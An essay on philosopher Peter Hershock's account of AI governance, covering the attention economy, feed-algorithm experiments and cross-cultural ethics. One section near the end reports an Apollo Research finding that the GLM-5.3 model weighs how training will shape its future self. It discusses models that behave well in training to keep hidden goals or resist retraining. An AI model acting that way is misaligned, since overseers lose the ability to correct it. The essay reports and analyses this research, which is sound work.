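# Peter D. Hershock on the global governance of intelligent technology

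## Who is Peter Hershock, and what does he mean by intelligent technology?

Peter D. Hershock is a philosopher at the East-West Center, a research and education institution in Honolulu, who uses Buddhist ideas to think about the social effects of technology. Much of his recent work is about artificial intelligence and how humanity should govern it. He thinks the hardest questions about AI are conflicts among human values, which better engineering cannot settle. He argues that we need to govern "intelligent technology". By this he means the whole system of data gathering, machine learning, connectivity and the human practices around them, as distinct from any single AI product.

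Hershock earned his doctorate in Asian and comparative philosophy at the University of Hawai'i, according to AI & Faith, an organization he advises. He says in AI & Faith's *Featured Interview with Peter Hershock* that his Buddhist practice began in 1978, when he started studying with a Korean Zen teacher, and that his interest in technology began with a trip to Bali in the mid-1980s. There he met children who could discuss the American television series *MacGyver* but did not know the Hindu epic the *Mahābhārata*. He came to think that media could colonize consciousness much as empires had colonized land, and this concern led him to write *Reinventing the Wheel: A Buddhist Response to the Information Age* (1999).

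For many years, Hershock's main job was directing the East-West Center's Asian Studies Development Program, which helps college teachers bring the study of Asia into undergraduate courses. He already held the post when Pastreich interviewed him in *The Crisis in Education in Korea and the World* (2012). By March 2026, the Buddhist magazine Tricycle listed him as the program's past director and an adjunct senior fellow. *Valuing Diversity* (2012) extended his Buddhist approach to questions of equity. He turned to AI during a 2017-18 fellowship at Peking University, when he began *Buddhism and Intelligent Technology* (2021), according to the Berggruen Institute's *Peter Hershock*. Hershock told AI & Faith that he spent six months in China on the fellowship, and that how quickly people there took up smartphones and social media convinced him the rest of the world was heading the same way. *Consciousness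 Mattering* (2023) develops the theory of mind and karma behind his position.

### Tools and technologies

Hershock set out his vocabulary most fully in *Ethics and the Risks of Intelligent Technology* (2020), a working paper for the East-West Center. He defines intelligence there as "adaptive conduct." Adaptation means changing in order to persist in a changing environment. "Conduct" comes from a Latin word for bringing together, and he uses it to stress that an actor and what it acts on affect each other. Intelligence in this sense involves learning and goals but does not require self-awareness, so a recommendation algorithm or any living species can have it.

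Hershock does see one large difference between living things and machine-learning systems. Living things can die, and evolution has given them aversions that reflect this, whereas in his account the only risk for a machine-learning system is being wrong. The system's mistakes are good training data, but they harm the people they affect.

Hershock's central distinction is between tools and technologies. A tool is an artifact that has a location and does a particular kind of work, such as a phone, a rifle or a piece of software. We can judge a tool by how well it does that work, and we can choose not to use it, which he calls an "exit right." A technology is a system of material and conceptual practices that takes shape around people's aims and then reshapes those aims. People take part in a technology rather than use it, and they have no real way out. Someone who throws away a smartphone still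 lives among employers, banks and friends who arrange their affairs by smartphone. Because a technology changes what people want to do as well as how they do it, Hershock says we can evaluate it fully only in ethical terms, by asking how it affects relations among people and between people and the world.

Hershock defines technology broadly enough to include systems of exchange and the institution of marriage, because they too give structure and scale to human intentions. His definition covers most of what a social scientist would call an institution, which matters for interpreting his claim that technologies offer no exit.

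His main example is the gun. American gun-rights advocates say that people, not guns, kill people. Hershock considers this slogan deceptive because it reduces the matter to one person, one object and the moment of firing. A government that accepted this framing and wanted fewer accidents and fewer crimes with stolen weapons could require a biometric lock on every gun, so that only the registered owner and people with formal permission could fire it. The lock might work very well, stopping both a child who found the gun and a burglar who stole it from firing it.

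What Hershock calls weapons technology would remain unchanged. People could still harm one another from a distance. They would still see the advantage of doing so from as far away as possible and plan attack and defense accordingly, in violent homes as well as between rival states. The lock would not stop a mass shooter who lawfully owns his gun. Hershock sees the shooting as the last event in a long distortion of the shooter's relations with other people, one that has made killing at a distance seem like a reasonable way out.

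I think the example proves less than he wants.

Rules about tools can also change the setting. Where very few people own guns, householders have less reason to fear an armed intruder or to arm themselves, which is the kind of change in the "decision environment" that Hershock has in mind. A rule requiring biometric locks leaves the technology unchanged, but other rules about tools may change it.

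### Problems and predicaments

In the 2020 journal article *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game*, Hershock also distinguishes problems, which people can solve, from predicaments, which they can only resolve. *AI as Karmic Accelerator*, a Buddhism & AI Initiative essay that draws on his scholarship, gives the clearest short definitions. A problem arises when our existing methods stop achieving one of our goals, and we can say in advance what would count as a solution. We face a predicament when we find that our own goals conflict, so a better way of achieving one of them leaves the conflict in place. Resolving it requires people to understand where the conflict comes from and commit to changed values, which alters why they act as well as how.

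Climate change is the standard example. Cutting car emissions is a problem that electric vehicles can solve effectively, but climate change as a whole is a predicament. In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Attention Economy*, a 2020 lecture at Harvard, Hershock pointed out that humanity had known about climate change for at least fifty years and still had no adequate global commitments. He attributed this failure to conflict among environmental, economic, political and cultural values, not to a lack of science or engineering. He expects AI to follow the same course much faster, perhaps in ten or twenty years, compared with two hundred for fossil fuels.

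He has kept to this diagnosis. In *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, Hershock (2025) contrasts the technical "alignment problem" of making AI systems deliver what designers and users want with an "alignment predicament," in which those wants conflict and AI amplifies the conflict. In *Intimacy as a Quality of Attending*, Hershock (2026) again describes humanity's greatest challenges as predicaments that no technical solution can settle.

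The boundary moves more than these formulas suggest. When clean power gets cheaper, economic growth does less damage to the climate, even if everyone's priorities stay the same. Engineering can therefore reduce a conflict of values without resolving it. Hershock's claim is most plausible if it means that some conflict will remain after the engineering, and that somebody will have to decide which goals take priority.

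### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Hershock's account of what can go wrong draws on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). At the time, analysts usually divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses a system for unethical ends, such as faking a voice to commit fraud. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They wanted analysts to also ask how a technology changes the incentives and surroundings of everyone involved, which they called a structural perspective.

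Their historical example is the European railroad system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still dispute, this helped to start and widen a war that many states entered for defensive reasons. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could pose a comparable danger to nuclear deterrence. If better data analysis allowed one state to track another's missile submarines, the second state might escalate first in a crisis for fear of losing its power to retaliate, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

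Hershock fits these ideas to his own distinction by treating accident and misuse as risks of tools, and structural risk as a risk of technologies. His discussion of algorithms that rank people for loans, jobs and school places illustrates this, and is a better guide to policy than the gun example. A lender whose model treats some applicants unfairly can train it on fuller data and stop using zip codes as a stand-in for payment history. Regulators can audit the industry for predatory uses. But if every lender, employer and school relied on accurate, audited predictions, people could still be constrained by their own past, or by the pasts of relatives and friends, even with nothing broken and nobody cheating. Audits do not determine whether a society should want such a system.

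Hershock's pairing is neater than its source. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a complement to the other two perspectives, and one of their cases is an accident with structural causes. When an Uber test car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. A regulator who classified that crash as "tool risk" would miss most of the explanation. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later essay that builds on Zwetsloot and Dafoe's work, warns that a separate category of structural risks would have vague boundaries.

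Hershock also differs from Zwetsloot and Dafoe on the cure. They look to norms and institutions that shift the behavior of many actors at once, and cite the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rival governments can sign such a treaty without much change in their values, because each gains from it. If all structural risks from AI were like this, hard bargaining might be enough, without any change in our values. Hershock's case for changing them needs the further premise that intelligent technology affects what people want, and he draws on Buddhism here.

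### Karma and the amplifier

Hershock bases his argument on two Buddhist ideas. The first is interdependence. He holds a strong version of it, in which relationships are more basic than the things they relate, and a separate individual is an abstraction from those relationships. It follows that using a technology always changes the person who uses it.

The second is karma. Hershock uses the word to mean that persistent patterns of values, intentions and actions produce matching patterns of experience and opportunity, not that people are rewarded or punished in a later life. Karma works as a feedback spiral, and his main example is desire. In his words, "getting better at getting what we want depends on getting better at wanting." But wanting something means feeling that it is missing, so a person who becomes expert at wanting must keep finding something missing, and whatever she gets cannot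 satisfy her for long. The pursuit of control works the same way, because people who grow skilled at control keep seeing situations that need more of it.

Hershock thinks some desires are good. A teacher who wants her students to surpass her has to learn to help more and more kinds of student, and that spiral is a good one. Buddhist texts distinguish *taṇhā*, compulsive craving, from *chanda*, the desire that moves someone to practice.

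The spiral is doubtful as a general law. A town that installs better plumbing gets better at getting water, but its residents don't have to become thirstier. The spiral needs something that rewards new wants. Hershock finds such a reward in the attention economy, where firms make money by capturing people's attention and the data that comes with it, so this part of his case rests on evidence about those firms rather than on the whole of Buddhist metaphysics. He also maintains that suffering is never a matter of chance or natural law. A reader who rejects that claim, citing earthquakes for example, can still accept that repeated choices train desires.

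The same loop explains why Hershock sets AI apart from earlier technologies, which he describes as passive conductors of human intentions. Intelligent technology, he argues, actively amplifies them. A telephone line carries a conversation without learning what would keep the speakers talking, whereas a machine-learning system collects data on what people do, predicts what they want, acts on the prediction and adjusts to the response. Hershock writes that people, who have always been the agents of technology, are now also its "patients," acted on by systems that work to shape their experience. Because the system takes up whatever values it encounters, it also scales up the conflicts among them at machine speed. He fears this could end in an "ethical singularity," the point at which humanity loses the chance to re-evaluate its aims because automated systems already enact them.

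The systems also fill in what people leave unsaid, so the more a person delegates, the more of the intention the machine supplies. In the Harvard lecture, Hershock described Viv, a voice assistant that could take a request for roses and a dinner reservation for the user's mother, then work out her favorite restaurant from old emails and Facebook posts. In Buddhistdoor Global's *Consciousness, Attention, and Intelligent Technology*, he calls such systems "karmic intermediaries" because they anticipate, interpret and enact intentions on a person's behalf.

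The term "passive conductor" fits poorly with the rest of Hershock's theory, because if weapons technology changed what attack and defense mean, it was never merely passive. The contrast works better if it is about learning. Older technologies changed people's aims slowly and in much the same way for everybody, whereas a learning system can adjust to each person during use. "Amplifier" is also limited, since it suggests that a human intention goes in and the same intention comes out louder. The Buddhism & AI Initiative calls AI agents "agential partners" that can work for increasingly long periods without oversight, yet it classes an advanced agent that strays from its user's purpose as an accident, and therefore as a tool risk. An agent that pursues something nobody asked for fits neither description well. Hershock's language has shifted a little. In 2025 he called AI a wish-fulfilling mirror,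 but in April 2026 he wrote that it "is not merely a mirror," because it emulates human conduct.

### Can the distinction guide policy?

The account above depends on a distinction between tools and technologies that is blurry. Hershock counts even an electricity grid as a tool because people can always opt out of it, but few households in a modern city could. The Buddhism & AI Initiative concedes that a tool such as the smartphone can become so embedded in daily life that refusing it is practically impossible, and describes this as the start of "a new relational dynamic." So a tool can become something like a technology simply because enough people adopt it, and whether people can opt out depends on how much they would have to give up. A legislator who tried to write one set of rules for tools and another for technologies would not know how to classify a phone, or a chatbot that a third of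 a school's pupils already rely on.

The distinction works better as two questions about the same system. The first is whether the system does its job safely and fairly, which a regulator can largely test before release. The second is what happens once nearly everyone has it and refusing it becomes difficult. Testing a single product can't answer the second question, because the answer depends on what many firms and users do over years. A hiring model could easily do well on the first question and still do badly on the second. Law also affects how hard it is to refuse a technology. For example, requiring banks to keep a counter open for customers without smartphones makes it easier to go without one. Hershock treats the inability to opt out as part of what a technology is, but it also depends partly on what governments choose to do.

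## Why does he fear the concentration of data and commercial power?

Hershock's economic argument starts from the fact that a technology gets harder to refuse as more people adopt it. In *The Intelligence Revolution and the New Great Game* (2020), he argues that digital networks leave a few firms in control of much of what people see online. These firms learn to predict what people want and then to influence it, and governments that want the same data have little reason to stop them.

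### The two attention economies

Hershock's argument begins with the economist Herbert Simon's 1971 observation that an abundance of information makes attention scarce. Newspapers and broadcasters had long made money from that scarcity by drawing a large audience and selling advertisers access to it. Hershock calls this business the Attention Economy 1.0. Everybody in the audience saw the same advertisement, and the advertiser learned little more than whether sales went up.

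The internet and the smartphone brought on what he calls the Attention Economy 2.0. He explains the change by comparing hierarchies with networks. A place in a hierarchy is worth more the closer it is to the top, so a growing hierarchy has less to offer the people who join at the bottom. A network, by contrast, becomes more useful to each member as others join. Someone choosing a messaging app wants the one her friends already use, and her choice gives the next person a reason to pick it. In *Valuing Intelligence*, the handout for a talk on the same theme, Hershock adds that successful networks absorb their rivals or deprive them of members, until joining no longer seems optional.

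Data gives the winners a second advantage. Users do what Hershock calls "double duty" because they are customers for individually targeted goods and services, and their clicks and pauses also produce the data that trains the firm's systems to target them better. Better targeting holds their attention longer, which yields more data. His example in the handout is Netflix, whose recommendation algorithm earned the company a billion dollars a year by getting subscribers to pick a film within 90 seconds, the average time they would browse before switching to another service.

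A firm that can predict what a person will choose can also decide which options to show her and in what order. In his 2025 essay, Hershock treats this as two powers, one to predict behavior and one to produce it, neither of which requires force. Writing for Buddhistdoor Global, he compares the algorithms to electrodes in the brain that can make a patient move and believe she meant to. The comparison goes too far, because a recommendation has to appeal to a person's reasons, which an electrode bypasses, and people ignore most of the recommendations they see.

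The last step in his argument is the role of the state. Firms need governments to permit the collection of personal data, or at least not to object, and governments can use the same data to watch citizens and steer opinion. Hershock calls the results "arranged marriages" between the attention economy and the surveillance state. He cites China's pilots of a commercially designed social credit system, and the use of social media to influence the Brexit vote and the 2016 American election. These cases differ more than the metaphor suggests. In China a government worked with companies, whereas in 2016 outsiders exploited platforms they did not own. Governments also sometimes oppose what firms do with personal data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, had restricted its use since 2018, two years before Hershock's paper appeared.

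### The New Great Game

Historians use "the Great Game" for the rivalry between the British and Russian empires in Central Asia. Hershock uses it more loosely, for imperial competition over land and labor. In his New Great Game, companies and states compete for human attention. The prize is control over what people notice and want, which he calls the colonization of consciousness.

Hershock argues that choice and control work together. People accept corporate and political control in exchange for more convenient choices, so a firm or a government can extend its control by offering more of them. An American shopper and a Chinese commuter may both hand over their data because the service is good. Partly for this reason, and partly because the United States, the European Union, Britain, Russia and China all have their own aims, he rejects the idea of a contest between a West that values choice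 and an East that values control. He concludes that smart societies will transform human experience whichever ideology their builders hold.

That conclusion understates the difference ideology makes. Two people may give up the same data for the same convenience, but it matters a great deal whether they can sue the company, read a newspaper that criticizes it, or vote out the government that shares the data.

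Hershock thinks the competition for attention matters because freedom of intention depends on freedom of attention. He cites the psychologist William James, who held that our life experience equals what we have attended to. Buddhist texts distinguish between attention that attractive surfaces pull from one thing to the next and attention that a person directs and sustains. Only the second kind allows someone to notice that two of her aims conflict and to decide which should give way. A father who picks up his phone to check one message and puts it down forty minutes later may miss reading to his daughter without ever deciding to. Hershock would say that he lost his freedom of attention, and with it the freedom to form an intention.

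He fears that the same thing could happen to a whole society. In his 2020 working paper, Hershock defines ethics as the art of "course correction," in which people judge their aims as well as their means. At the ethical singularity, people would lose the chance to do this, and could no more escape the conflicts among their values than light can escape a black hole. Automated services could bring this about without any machine turning hostile, by satisfying desires so smoothly that few people would feel any need to ask whether those desires were good. In an interview, *On The Ethical Challenge of the Predicament of AI* (Richard and Hershock, 2022), he placed this point perhaps ten to twenty years away.

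In the working paper, Hershock also allows for a better outcome, in which intelligent technology makes conflicts of values so obvious that people deliberate about them more. He offers no way to tell which outcome is happening, so his forecast is hard to check.

### How concentrated is the market?

Hershock's main evidence for the dominance of a few firms came from a 2017 report by the news site Axios, which said that Google and Facebook took 83 percent of new online advertising revenue worldwide, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent another 15 percent. These are shares of revenue growth, and a firm can take most of a year's growth while holding much less of the whole market. He also observed that the seven largest companies by market value in 2019 were Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba. But Apple earned most of its money from devices, and Microsoft from software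 and cloud services, so the list shows that technology firms had become very large but is weaker evidence that trade in attention had made them so.

Advertising has since moved further in the direction he described. *WARC forecasts social media ad spend gains 21.3% to $394.6bn in 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the research firm WARC expects social media, search and retail media (advertisements on shopping sites) to take 66.4 percent of a $1.34 trillion market in 2026. WARC expects television advertising to grow by 1.2 percent and publishing to shrink by 2.4 percent. The Media Leader (2026), in *Social video to overtake TV amid ‘radical uncertainty’ in global ad market*, draws on two other forecasts and also describes growth as increasingly concentrated.

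WARC's totals are by type of media, while Hershock's were by company, so WARC's cannot show whether Google and Facebook have kept their lead. The rise of retail media has made Amazon a major seller of advertising, which suggests that the group of leading companies has grown slightly. A market with four or five giant sellers instead of two would still fit Hershock's account.

### What happens when researchers change a feed

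It is harder to show that platforms shape people as well as predict them. A feed that matches someone's opinions may have shaped those opinions or just adapted to them. Researchers can test which by changing feeds at random and comparing users' opinions afterward.

In the best-known early experiment on feed algorithms, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to replace some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Those users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

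Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that switching an algorithm off might come too late to reveal its effects. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed beforehand, those assigned to the algorithm became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. An index of their views on policy and current news moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party allegiance and their hostility to the other party did not change. For people already on the algorithm, switching it off had no effect on any of these attitudes.

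The likely reason is that users new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists it had shown them, and users who left the algorithm kept following the same accounts. This is close to what Hershock describes. People choose freely among options that a company's ranking has put in front of them, and those choices remain in place after the ranking is turned off. Gauthier and colleagues caution that people who pick a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure, such as a stronger desire for control.

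Another of their findings fits less well with Hershock's expectation that such systems will give each person exactly what she wants. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats, from 5.4 to 9.3 percent, as well as for Republicans and independents, from 52.4 to 54.2 percent. A shift in the same direction for everyone looks more like a newspaper's editorial line, which is an older reason to worry about a few owners controlling what people read.

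*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a second experiment on X. The researchers recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign and had them install a browser extension. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After three days without any change, the extension spent a week moving these posts down the feed for some participants and up for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

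Piccardi and colleagues then asked participants how warmly they felt toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale. Those who saw less hostile material were 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 points colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American partisan feeling, although the margins of error are wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero. About 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes also did not measurably affect how long people stayed or how often they shared posts, so a platform could probably show less of this material without losing much business.

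These effects are small. Widmer, a co-author of the seven-week study, acknowledged this to PsyPost but added that people have used algorithmic feeds for years. Neither experiment can show whether the effects build up or level off over years of use. The researchers also suggest, in a University of St.Gallen summary, that opinions on current issues change faster than political identities. So there is good evidence that feeds can shift opinions, but much less that they "sculpt who we become," as Hershock puts it. Neither team measured whether people became worse at directing their own attention, the loss that worries him most.

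### Do AI companies depend on attention?

Both experiments concern a platform that sells advertising, but many AI companies sell something else. The Chinese company Z.ai charges between $18 and $168 a month for programming help from its models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A subscriber who spends longer on such a service uses more computing power but brings in no extra money, so the company has little reason to hold her attention. Network effects are also weaker because a programming assistant, unlike a messaging app, is useful even to someone who knows nobody else using it. If a few firms come to dominate AI, the cost of chips and training may explain it better than Hershock's argument about networks.

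Advertising is now entering AI products, however. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Search Ads Will More Than Double to $22.9 Billion Next Year* that WPP Media expects advertisements in AI-generated search answers to earn $9.8 billion in 2026, $22.9 billion in 2027 and more than $120 billion in 2030. The 2026 figure is less than one percent of all advertising. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reports in *AI搜索广告迎来爆发期，WPP预计明年市场规模将达229亿美元* that the forecast covers ChatGPT as well as Google and Baidu, and that China accounts for about 52 percent of the 2026 total. Companies in both countries are adopting the same business model, as one would expect from Hershock's rejection of the East-West contrast.

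An assistant that depends on advertisers would have data on both what its user looks at and what she is trying to do. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* describes this as a shift from an attention economy to an "intention economy." Hershock's account of systems that interpret and carry out people's intentions fits ad-funded assistants better than his account of captured attention does. It also fits assistants sold by subscription, where the danger is that people hand over decisions they used to make themselves.

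Downloadable models are a more direct challenge. Z.ai has released its model GLM-5.3 on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the page there, *GLM-5.3*, describes how the company tested it. A company that runs the model on its own computers need not send Z.ai any data, which breaks the loop that turns users into unpaid trainers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* remarks that American firms have far greater resources than their Chinese rivals but cannot seem to pull away from them.

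Z.ai still decides what to release and when. It held back GLM-5.3's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for about two weeks after launch because of cybersecurity risks. Few households own hardware that could run such a model, so most people will probably keep using a company's service. Downloadable weights make it easier to start a rival service, but that service would still have to attract users.

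### Was superintelligence a distant worry?

In the 2020 paper, Hershock called artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do most intellectual work as well as people, "a long distant worry." In his talk handout, he was unsure that humanity would ever face superintelligence. He told Richard in 2022 that conflicts among human values were a greater threat than AI that departs from those values. Timing partly supported this ranking, because a danger ten or twenty years away deserves attention before one that may never arrive. That argument is much weaker by late 2026, because companies now sell systems that carry out long programming tasks by themselves, and the two dangers could easily arrive in the same decade.

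He also predicted in the working paper that no machine will be "autonomously risk averse" until general AI can generate values of its own. Machines may reduce risk if people have directed them to, but they will not account for new risks as they adapt.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports a behavior that this prediction did not anticipate. Højmark and Newman work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. While reading transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its actions might affect future versions of itself. It may reason that training could reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it takes this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers had not tried to elicit this reasoning, and the test environments did not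 mention training.

The finding doesn't show that GLM-5.3 has anything at stake the way a living thing does. Hershock could also say that training produced the habit, and Højmark and Newman do suspect that it developed from the model's pursuit of reward during training. But nobody appears to have asked for the habit, and the model's reasoning takes into account a risk outside its assigned task, which is hard to reconcile with the prediction.

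Højmark and Newman are concerned because a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals intact and pursue them later. Such a system would be dangerous whether or not human values conflict.

Hershock can reasonably reply that the more capable AI becomes, the more it matters who controls it. A firm or government whose machines can do most of its work depends less on the cooperation of employees and citizens, and a perfectly obedient system would take its owner's side in any conflict. This makes concentration more alarming, but it also changes his argument, because the power now comes from what the machines can do. People in full command of their own attention would be just as exposed to it.

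The Apollo report also suggests that he may not need to rank the two dangers. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it assumed its developers wanted. If a future model succeeded in guarding such goals against retraining, people who later changed their minds might be unable to change the model. That would be very close to an ethical singularity, brought about by the kind of machine behavior that Hershock considered remote. Spreading models widely would reduce the control of a few firms, but it is a poor defense against this danger. No one can recall the copies of a model that turns out to protect the wrong goals, and GLM-5.3 is already available to download.

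## Why should ethical deliberation across cultures come before technical standards?

Someone has to decide what AI systems should be for, whether a few firms control them or anyone can download them. Hershock thinks technical standards cannot settle this question. In the October 2020 working paper, he grants that codes of professional conduct and global legal institutions may be enough to deal with accidents and misuse. But he says structural risks, which arise when a technology changes the setting in which people make decisions, call for "sustained international, intercultural and intergenerational ethical deliberation and improvisation."

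Deliberation comes before technical standards mainly in the sense that it has higher authority. Hershock calls engineers' work on safety and bias important, and he does not ask them to stop writing standards until the deliberation is over. Engineers can write a standard for building a face-recognition system that works equally well on everybody, but someone else has to decide whether the police should scan crowds with it. Deliberation would also have to come first in time for uses that are hard to reverse, because a decision about whether to use a technology is worth little once everyone depends on it. In *Inequality, Social Cohesion and the Post-Pandemic Acceleration of Intelligent Technology*, Hershock (2020) warned that emergency measures against COVID-19 could spread intelligent technology in ways that people could not easily reverse.

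### What the lists of principles leave out

By 2020, companies, governments and other organizations had published dozens of sets of AI principles. Hershock observes that these all endorsed AI that is "human-centered" and aligned with human values, but generally did not define "human-centered" or rank the values. They also called for AI that is accountable, explainable, robust, safe, fair and protective of privacy, as if the meaning of these words were settled. Cultures differ over privacy, and there is no agreed standard of safety even for autonomous weapons.

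Most of the lists said very little about unemployment, inequality, social cohesion or political manipulation. Hershock sees this as a division of labor in which ethics covers the design of AI and politicians deal with its social costs. This leaves ethics mostly with goals that engineers can define and measure, and people can easily mistake proof that a system is safe for permission to use it everywhere. He calls this "green lighting." He notes that corporations and governments with a stake in AI paid for many of the best-known lists, but he doesn't want to dwell on their motives, because blaming a few bad actors would again draw attention away from how the technology changes everyone's surroundings.

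Hershock's example of loan scoring shows the limits of technical standards. Even if a model is accurate and audited, someone still has to decide whether a careful borrower should pay more because her brother defaulted, weighing the lender's gain in efficiency against the harm to her. Hershock also asks how the distribution of income and opportunity would change if every institution made such predictions, and whether the result would be compatible with democracy.

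But legislatures regularly answer questions like these, and a country can decide for itself whether lenders may use relatives' records. The case for deliberating *across* cultures has to come from systems and rules that cross borders. Hershock's example of phone tracking illustrates this better. During the pandemic, governments used smartphones to trace infections and check that people stayed at home. Hershock writes that people in liberal democracies generally accepted a temporary loss of privacy, though some objected to its continuing afterward. In China, where the government has a legal right to all data produced in the country, he says citizens generally saw the tracking as smart governance. An international standard that only required governments to "protect privacy" would hide this disagreement, since officials in Beijing and Berlin could both accept it and then build very different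 systems.

Hershock cites no surveys for either side of this contrast, and a Chinese citizen who disliked the tracking had fewer safe ways to say so. The example is therefore better evidence that governments disagree about privacy than that cultures do.

### Do the principles already agree?

One reply to Hershock is that the world's AI principles have already converged. Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, examined a database of more than 100 ethics frameworks from places including the European Union, Japan, China and Canada, and from firms such as Google, Baidu and Tencent. Fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and accountability recur across them. So do human well-being, sustainability and long-term responsibility, which suggests that Hershock's complaint about missing social costs is too sweeping, at least today. UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation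 on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021, the year after Hershock's paper, and Younas credits it with helping different traditions respond to one another.

The frameworks agree less than their shared vocabulary suggests. Younas identified the themes by interpreting the database's keywords, and acknowledges that traditions can mean different things by the same term. Fairness may refer to equity in a rights-based ethics, social harmony in Confucian thought or divine justice in Islamic jurisprudence. Many frameworks also cite or echo one another. Younas takes this as a sign of dialogue, but some of it could be copying.

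There is good evidence that organizations around the world agree on which topics matter, but much less evidence that they agree on what to do when two of those topics conflict. Hershock's main complaint was about these conflicts. Two regulators who both believe in fairness could still disagree about the borrower and her brother. Shared words are still useful, because a government that has publicly promised fairness has to defend its actions as fair.

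### The alignment predicament and the humane standard

Hershock's "alignment predicament" is the same point applied to AI systems. Suppose engineers succeed in making AI do what its users want. A landlord's AI assistant looks for every legal way to raise the rent, and his tenant's looks for every legal ground to withhold it. Both systems are aligned with their users, and the dispute gets worse. The Buddhism & AI Initiative expects AI to intensify conflicts in this way unless developers design it to help people resolve them.

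That prediction is too confident, since the two assistants might also find a compromise that the landlord and tenant had missed. The predicament also doesn't make the technical problem less important, because even if people agreed on better goals, they would still need machines that reliably followed those goals.

If human values conflict and some are destructive, making AI "human-centered" is not obviously a good aim. In his conversation with Richard, Hershock quotes his first Buddhist teacher, the Korean Zen master Seung Sahn, who called human beings "the number one bad animal." Humans have committed genocide because of deeply held beliefs and built enough nuclear weapons to make the Earth uninhabitable. They have also created families, cultural traditions and schools. Hershock uses "humane" to describe the direction he wants people and their technology to take. His benchmarks are the six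 Buddhist perfections: generosity, moral clarity, patience, effort, attentiveness and wisdom. None of them has an end point, and he says even conduct we now consider good is "not good enough."

Hershock's complaint about "human-centered" can also be made about "humane." A regulator who has to approve or reject a product can do little with a standard that keeps rising and that nobody ever fully meets. "Humane" is easier to use as a question for people deciding what a technology is for.

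### Why an ecosystem and not a code?

Hershock wants an "ethical ecosystem" in which many ethical systems contribute to shared decisions, rather than one global code that defines what is humane, because every system has blind spots. He names liberalism, communitarianism, Confucianism, Islam and the thought of indigenous peoples as possible contributors. In the Great Game paper, he points out that the main Western theories, which focus on virtue, duty or consequences, were not responses to new technologies, and he doubts that variations on them or on Confucian ethics will be enough. More recently, computer ethicists have usually looked for a universal standpoint for separating good uses from bad, an approach he thinks adaptive machines undermine.

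Drawing on several traditions may not reveal what each one misses, because they may share a blind spot. Hershock himself told Richard that past generations would have advised us to educate women for domestic life, and people in many traditions would have agreed.

Hershock's answer depends on what he means by diversity. In the 2025 essay, he compares an ecosystem with a zoo. A zoo may contain many species, but they do nothing for one another, so it has variety without diversity. In a healthy ecosystem, the differences among species help to sustain the whole. People likewise have to go beyond differing *from* one another and learn to differ *for* one another, in ways that the others value. If a Confucian, a Muslim and a liberal on a committee on care robots each read out a statement and go home, the committee has only variety. It begins to achieve diversity if, for example, the Confucian's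 account of what children owe their parents makes the liberal rethink what the robot should do.

This makes it difficult to design an institution. Rules can guarantee a wide range of stakeholders seats on a committee, but Hershock says that their input does not amount to ethical diversity, which requires improvisation that nobody can coerce.

Another question is which views to admit. Hershock told Richard that we should recognize "the truth and value of all perspectives" on a humane future, but he is not neutral among values. The East-West Center's *Scholars urge a "revolution in human nature"* (2021) reports that he wants an ecosystem that privileges compassion, creativity, diversity, cooperation and responsible stewardship. Taken literally, "all perspectives" would include that of a government that considers it humane to monitor a religious minority for the minority's own good. Hershock's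 idea of differing for others also gives him a reason to reject that government's view, because the minority does not value being monitored.

Someone still has to apply that test, and the government will not report its own failure. A minimum set of human rights would help. Hershock writes that justice in the coming era will require more than systems of human rights, which implies that he would keep them. He could accept them as a common minimum with little change to his theory, since a short list of things nobody may do is far from a complete ethical code.

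Rights would not settle every deadlock, though. Younas warns that treating ethical traditions as incommensurable can end in stalemate. If states cannot agree on whether a weapon may choose its own targets, the stalemate benefits those that want such weapons, because they will go on building them. An ethical ecosystem therefore needs a voting procedure, or at least a rule about what happens while people disagree, but Hershock's account provides neither.

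### Care robots and the question of who speaks for a culture

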